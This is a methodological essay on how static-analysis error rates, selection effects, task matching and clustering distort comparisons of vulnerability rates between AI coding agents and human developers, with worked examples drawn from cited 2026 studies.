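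Similar percentages can also measure different things. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports Bandit findings in 49 of 322 merged agent requests, or 15.3%, almost the same share as Rabbi and colleagues found with Semgrep. But these requests reorganise existing code, and 22 of the 49 only removed findings. The other 27, or 8.4% of the 322, introduced at least one.

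All 27 of those requests also removed at least one old finding. Some may have replaced one risky call with another, but in others an old finding may look new only because refactoring moved or renamed the code. The true share of requests that made the code riskier may therefore be well below 8.4%.

Rates based on net changes, like those that Hasan and colleagues report, can't be compared with any of these, because they leave out replacements.

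### What a paper has to report

Some papers describe their settings well. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares functions written by people and by AI, applies the same Semgrep security rules to all three of its languages and publishes the list. The model-editing study with 41 CodeQL queries includes a manual check of 40 programs, 20 that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it hadn't. Checking both groups can reveal missed flaws as well as false alarms, but 40 programs are too few to measure either rate precisely. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran state that their "vulnerability rate" is a flag rate, the share of programs with at least one finding, and doesn't show that the flagged programs are exploitable.

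To interpret a rate, readers need at least the following:

- the analyzer's release, the exact rules and a saved copy of any rules downloaded from a registry
- the thresholds for severity and confidence, and the rule for combining tools if there are several
- the files and lines that count, and how many files the analyzer failed to scan
- the baseline and the rule for matching old findings with new ones
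- the number of findings and the number of changes that contain them, along with the total number of changes and added lines
- the number of findings from each rule, separately for each group being compared
- the results of a manual check of security findings, with the assumptions about what an attacker controls.

If a study published every finding with its rule, file and commit, readers who distrust a rule could remove it and recalculate the rate. From the totals that Liu and colleagues published, readers can calculate that 9,218 findings remain without the two rules with the most findings. To calculate how far the reported rate of 1.7% of commits would fall, they would also need to know which commits have no other findings.

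## Whether errors cancel when agents are compared with human developers

Using the same analyzer on code from agents and human developers cancels only part of its error, even when its recall and specificity are the same for both groups. A common defence of automated counts is that false alarms and misses may distort each group's rate but affect both groups alike, so the comparison should still hold. This defence assumes equal recall and equal specificity.

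### What equal errors do

The earlier formula for the flagged share *q*, with recall *r*, specificity *s* and true rate *b*, has a second form:

*q* = *rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) = (1 − *s*) + (*r* + *s* − 1)*b*

In the second form, 1 − *s* is a constant that false alarms add to both groups' rates. Subtracting the human rate from the agent rate removes it:

*q*(agents) − *q*(humans) = (*r* + *s* − 1) × (*b*(agents) − *b*(humans))

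The measured difference therefore has the right sign as long as the analyzer flags insecure code more often than secure code, but it is smaller than the true difference. In a ratio, the constant stays in both the numerator and the denominator and moves the result closer to 1.

CodeQL's results on the GPT-4o samples that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled by hand show how strong this effect can be. Its recall was 0.34, and it wrongly flagged about 10.7% of the secure samples, a specificity of about 0.89.

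Suppose agents truly introduce a vulnerability in 2% of their changes and people in 1%. The flagged shares are then

agents: 0.34 × 0.02 + 0.107 × 0.98 ≈ 11.2%

humans: 0.34 × 0.01 + 0.107 × 0.99 ≈ 10.9%

In this illustrative example, agents make twice as many insecure changes as human developers, but the analyzer flags agents' changes only 1.02 times as often. The specificity used here comes from whole programs. Before-and-after scans flag far fewer changes, so their specificity must be higher. The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates. Two of its rows use results from *SAGA* (2026), which introduces a new analyzer and compares it with existing ones on known vulnerabilities.

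| Error rates used | Recall | Specificity | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on the GPT-4o samples | 34% | 89.3% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 1.02 |
| Highest values for existing tools in *SAGA* | 59.7% | 95.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.12 |
| CodeQL's recall with a specificity of 99% | 34% | 99% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.25 |
| The new analyzer in *SAGA* | 100% | 99.15% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.54 |

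When insecure changes are rare, specificity affects the measured ratio between agents and human developers much more than recall does. Even an analyzer that misses nothing and raises false alarms on fewer than one secure change in 100 can make a doubling in the rate of insecure changes look like an increase of about half. With no false alarms, the measured ratio would be exactly 2 at any recall, as long as recall was the same for both groups, because equal miss rates cancel in a ratio.

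A smaller gap is also harder to detect. With the error rates in the first row, a study would need about 280,000 changes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 2,300 if the analyzer were perfect.

Because false alarms can hide a real difference, "no difference" is the least trustworthy result an automated comparison can produce. Kraishan, for example, found negligible differences per line between each agent and human developers. The agents' code may be as secure as the human developers' code, or false alarms may have hidden a difference.

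### Correcting the flagged share

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

*b* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is the same equation as the earlier correction for AI triage, with 1 − *s* as the share of false alarms kept. The correction seems to be rarely used in code scanning. Kraishan, for instance, reports uncorrected shares, as do Liu and colleagues.

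In the CodeQL example, the correction turns 11.2% back into 2% and 10.9% back into 1% only if the specificity estimate is almost exactly right. With a specificity of 90% instead of 89.3%, the same flagged shares give 4.9% for agents and 3.9% for humans. With 88.5%, the agents' rate is −1.5%, which is impossible. Firouzi and Ghafari's data have about 660 secure samples, enough to estimate the specificity only to within about 2.4 percentage points, so the uncertainty is larger than the whole effect.

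The correction fails when *r* + *s* is close to 1, because it then divides by almost zero. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* reports that a 2026 release of CodeQL flagged 20.7% of the C and C++ versions with a known vulnerability and 21.3% of the repaired versions, so *r* + *s* − 1 was −0.006. If that analyzer flagged 20% of a new set of changes, the formula would give a true rate of 217%.

That is an unusually hard test because a repaired version may differ from the vulnerable one by only a few lines, and because the study counted every finding in the changed files, including old ones that a before-and-after scan would remove. CodeQL should do better at separating insecure changes from ordinary secure ones, but anyone who wants to use the correction has to measure how much better, which is still unknown.

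### When false alarms depend on the author

So far, we have assumed that the analyzer has the same error rates for both groups. If the rates differ even slightly, the analyzer can more often flag the group that makes fewer insecure changes. In the CodeQL example, raising the false-alarm rate on human code from 10.7% to 11% would make the analyzer flag human code slightly more often than agent code, although agents make twice as many insecure changes.

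The SWE-bench study by Sajadi and colleagues shows much larger differences than that. Over the full set of issues, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the Llama 3.3 candidates that passed the vote between tools and 71% of the developers'. In the test set, they confirmed 23% for OpenHands and 7% for SWE-agent. The developers' figure is based on only 17 candidates, so the true share could be from about 47% to 87%, but even the low end is far above both agents' figures.

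A low survival rate alone doesn't prove that the analyzers raise more false alarms on an author's code, because it also falls when real flaws are rarer. The number of rejected candidates is more direct evidence, since all five sources in this table worked on the same 2,294 issues.

| Source | Passed the vote | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6 | 3 | 3 |
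| Llama 3.3 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 4 | 50 |
| OpenHands | 195 | 44 | 151 |

With the same analyzers, vote and issues, the number of rejected candidates ranges from 1 to 151. Before the review, SWE-agent appeared to have 18 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers. After the review, SWE-agent had four and the developers had two, a difference that could easily be chance.

A single correction factor can't fix this. Applying the 73% rate from a review of Llama's candidates to the agents would give an estimate of 142 vulnerabilities for OpenHands instead of 44, and 39 for SWE-agent instead of 4.

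Most of the gap for OpenHands comes from test and scratch files, which account for 122 of its 151 rejected candidates. In other files, 60% of candidates survived, not far below the figures for Llama and the developers. The analyzers may therefore be about equally reliable on the repairs themselves, and a study that removed scratch files first would come closer to the equal error rates that the defence depends on.

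Coding habits can also produce different error rates. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) found this when it compared 7,223 C++ solutions by three open models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest tasks. One of the tools it used, ESBMC, searches mathematically for inputs that would make a program fail. ESBMC couldn't read any program containing a convenience header that loads the whole standard library at once. The header was in 84% of the human programs and in none of those by Google's model Gemma.

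At first, ESBMC reached a verdict on only 7% of the human programs, so it can't have reported failures in more than 7% of them. It reported failures in 17% of Gemma's. After the researchers replaced the header and made two other harmless edits, it reported failures in 35% of the human programs and still 17% of Gemma's. Without those edits, a study that counted unreadable programs as clean would have concluded that Gemma's code was more dangerous than people's, but the repaired scan suggested the opposite.

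The other tools also gave conflicting results on whether the models or the humans did worse. Sanitizers, which report memory errors and number overflows as a program runs, caught errors in 9.3% of the models' programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjustment for how many tests each program passed, the models' odds of an error (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) were 2.15 times the human odds. With the static analyzer cppcheck, the models' odds of a finding were 0.68 times the human odds after adjustment for program length.

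Most cppcheck findings concern code quality, so the two tools weren't measuring the same thing. The models are also older open ones, and contest programs are short. Still, cppcheck didn't reliably predict which programs would fail when run, even though the models and the human developers had the same analyzer and the same tasks.

### Labelling a sample from each group

A study can avoid borrowing error rates by having people label a random sample of its own changes, separately for each group. The sample has to include unflagged changes, because flagged ones alone say nothing about misses. If *p* is the insecure share among the flagged changes in the sample and *m* the insecure share among the unflagged ones, the group's true rate is

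*b* = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*m*

This works even if the analyzer behaves differently on the two groups, since each group has its own *p* and *m*. But it requires reviewers to judge both groups by the same standard, which is easier if they don't know who wrote the code.

Reviewers would have to label many changes, because in the CodeQL example two thirds of the insecure changes are unflagged, and these make up only about 1.5% of the agents' unflagged changes and 0.7% of the humans'. If reviewers labelled 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged changes per group, they could expect to estimate that about 2% of the agents' changes and 1% of the humans' are insecure, with margins of error of 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points, which is barely enough to establish a difference. At ten minutes per change, the 3,000 reviews would take one person about three months.

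Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sajadi and colleagues labelled code that no analyzer had flagged, so their manual checks can't supply *m*.

### Merged patches and raw patches

Even with perfect labels, a comparison can be unfair if only one side's code has been reviewed. On SWE-bench, the developers' patches are the versions that maintainers merged, while the model patches are unreviewed output. Reviewers may have caught flaws in the developers' first drafts, which the study didn't scan. Many of the model patches wouldn't have been merged, since the version of OpenHands in the study resolved only 29% of the test issues.

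In Mahmud and colleagues' data, this kind of selection reverses the result. The human programs were solutions that the contest had accepted, and 75% of those tested passed all the available tests, compared with 19% of the models' programs. Overall, sanitizers caught errors more often in the models' programs, but among programs that passed every test, they caught errors in 3.6% of the human ones and 1.8% of the models'. This doesn't show that the models write safer code, because their passing programs are a small group and probably solve easier problems.

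Comparing only merged changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because maintainers filter the two groups differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) compared security-related pull requests in the same repositories and found that maintainers merged 61.5% of those by agents and 79.2% of those by people. If maintainers tend to reject insecure requests, the agents' merged code has passed a stricter filter and will look more secure than what the agents write. Studies should therefore compare first submissions to assess how agents code, and merged code to assess the risk to projects.

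### Matching the work

People don't assign tasks to agents at random. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, 1.32 times the share among human commits in the same projects. Fixing a bug in a date parser and building a new login page carry very different risks of introducing a vulnerability. If developers keep the sensitive work for themselves, agents will look safer than they are.

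Matching by repository removes some of this. Kraishan took 4,027 human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, limited them to the months when the agents were active, and capped the number per repository. But the headline comparison, in which 2.9% of agent requests and 4.6% of human ones had a match, appears to include every agent request analysed, and only 29% of the agent requests in the study came from those 810 repositories. Recalculating the result using only those repositories would make the comparison properly matched.

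Habits may also explain part of the gap. The two weaknesses that were clearly rarer in agent requests were passwords or keys written into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and the use of `eval` or `exec` (0.2% against 0.8%). Matching text patterns can't reliably separate real passwords from placeholders, so the first difference might be partly because people write more placeholders.

Matching by task is stricter. SWE-bench does this, since everyone starts from the same issue and the same version of the project. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* pairs human and AI functions written for the same purpose, but it relies entirely on static analysis, so the pairing controls for the task but not for analysis errors that depend on who wrote the code. The human versions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the two groups look more alike.

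Undeclared AI use in public repositories has a similar effect, and Liu and colleagues gave it as their reason for having no human group. Suppose 2% of agents' changes are insecure, compared with 1% of the changes humans write themselves. If AI tools wrote 30% of the supposedly human changes, and 2% of those were insecure, the human group's rate would rise to 1.3%. The ratio between the groups would then fall from 2 to about 1.5, even if the analyzer made no errors. Using changes from before coding assistants existed would avoid this, but the projects, libraries and tasks would also be older.

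### Per change, per file or per line

Agents and people also differ in how much code they change at once, so the result depends on whether vulnerabilities are counted in total or per changed file. On the SWE-bench test issues, OpenHands introduced about five times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as Llama (44 against nine). But OpenHands changed an average of 11.4 files per patch, compared with about 1.25 for Llama, so its rate per changed file was about half of Llama's.

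The per-file figure is too low for OpenHands, because its scratch files count as changed files but the reviewer excluded the findings in them. More generally, dividing by size lowers the rate when an agent or person writes more code than the task needs. If an agent solves a task in 500 lines that a person would solve in 50, and each version contains one vulnerability, the agent's rate per line is a tenth of the person's, although the project is no safer.

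The rate per task is the most useful for a team deciding whether to give a job to an agent, since it includes the risk from unnecessary code. Rates per line are better for comparing how carefully authors write, but they still need to be compared within size groups, because large changes may differ in kind from small ones. When Kraishan sorted requests into five size groups, the agents' lower density of matches appeared only in the largest.

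### Forty-four vulnerabilities in eleven issues

OpenHands's 44 confirmed vulnerabilities came from 11 issues, and three of those issues accounted for 35 of the vulnerabilities. The human developers' two vulnerabilities came from two issues. OpenHands therefore looks 22 times as bad by number of vulnerabilities, but 5.5 times as bad by number of affected issues.

The usual formulas for a margin of error assume independent observations, but vulnerabilities in the same patch are not independent. For example, an agent can produce ten findings from one decision by copying a risky function into ten files. Treating all the vulnerabilities as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 190 for the ratio of 22. Treating the affected issues as independent gives about 1.2 to 51 for the ratio of 5.5. The data still suggest that OpenHands did worse than the developers, but the intervals are too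 wide to estimate closely how much worse.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, describes the standard remedy, clustered standard errors. These account for how similar the observations within a group are. A group counts as one observation if its observations always agree, and the result is the same as with the ordinary formula if they are unrelated. In one real example from the paper, the adjustment made the standard error up to three times as large.

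Another method is to resample whole groups. A researcher draws repositories at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the changes from each, and recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For benchmark tasks, the researcher can draw issues instead, keeping the agent's and the developer's patches for each issue together.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) did this with repositories from AIDev, the dataset behind several of the pull-request studies, and some intervals became up to 14 times as wide. That is equivalent to making the sample about 200 times smaller, so 10,000 pull requests could provide as little information as 50 independent ones. One repository contributes 8,911 pull requests to AIDev, all affected by its coding style, its maintainers and any rule that misfires on its code.

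The right group is the largest one within which results are likely to be related. For public pull requests, that is usually the repository. On SWE-bench it is at least the issue, and arguably the project, since two of OpenHands's three worst issues are from Django. But the test set covers only 12 projects, which is too few for a reliable interval when results are grouped by project, and adding more issues from the same 12 wouldn't help much.

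The choice of method can decide the result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories to study how soon developers modify merged code. The study was about maintenance, not security, but its comparison between agents and people has the same structure. They analysed the data in many defensible ways, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted and which code they compared.

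Of 22 analyses across repositories, 15 found that developers modified code by the agent Devin sooner than human code when lines were treated as independent. Only three found this when the lines were grouped by repository, no more than when the authorship labels were randomly shuffled. None of the analyses found a difference when Devin's code was compared only with human code from the same repository.
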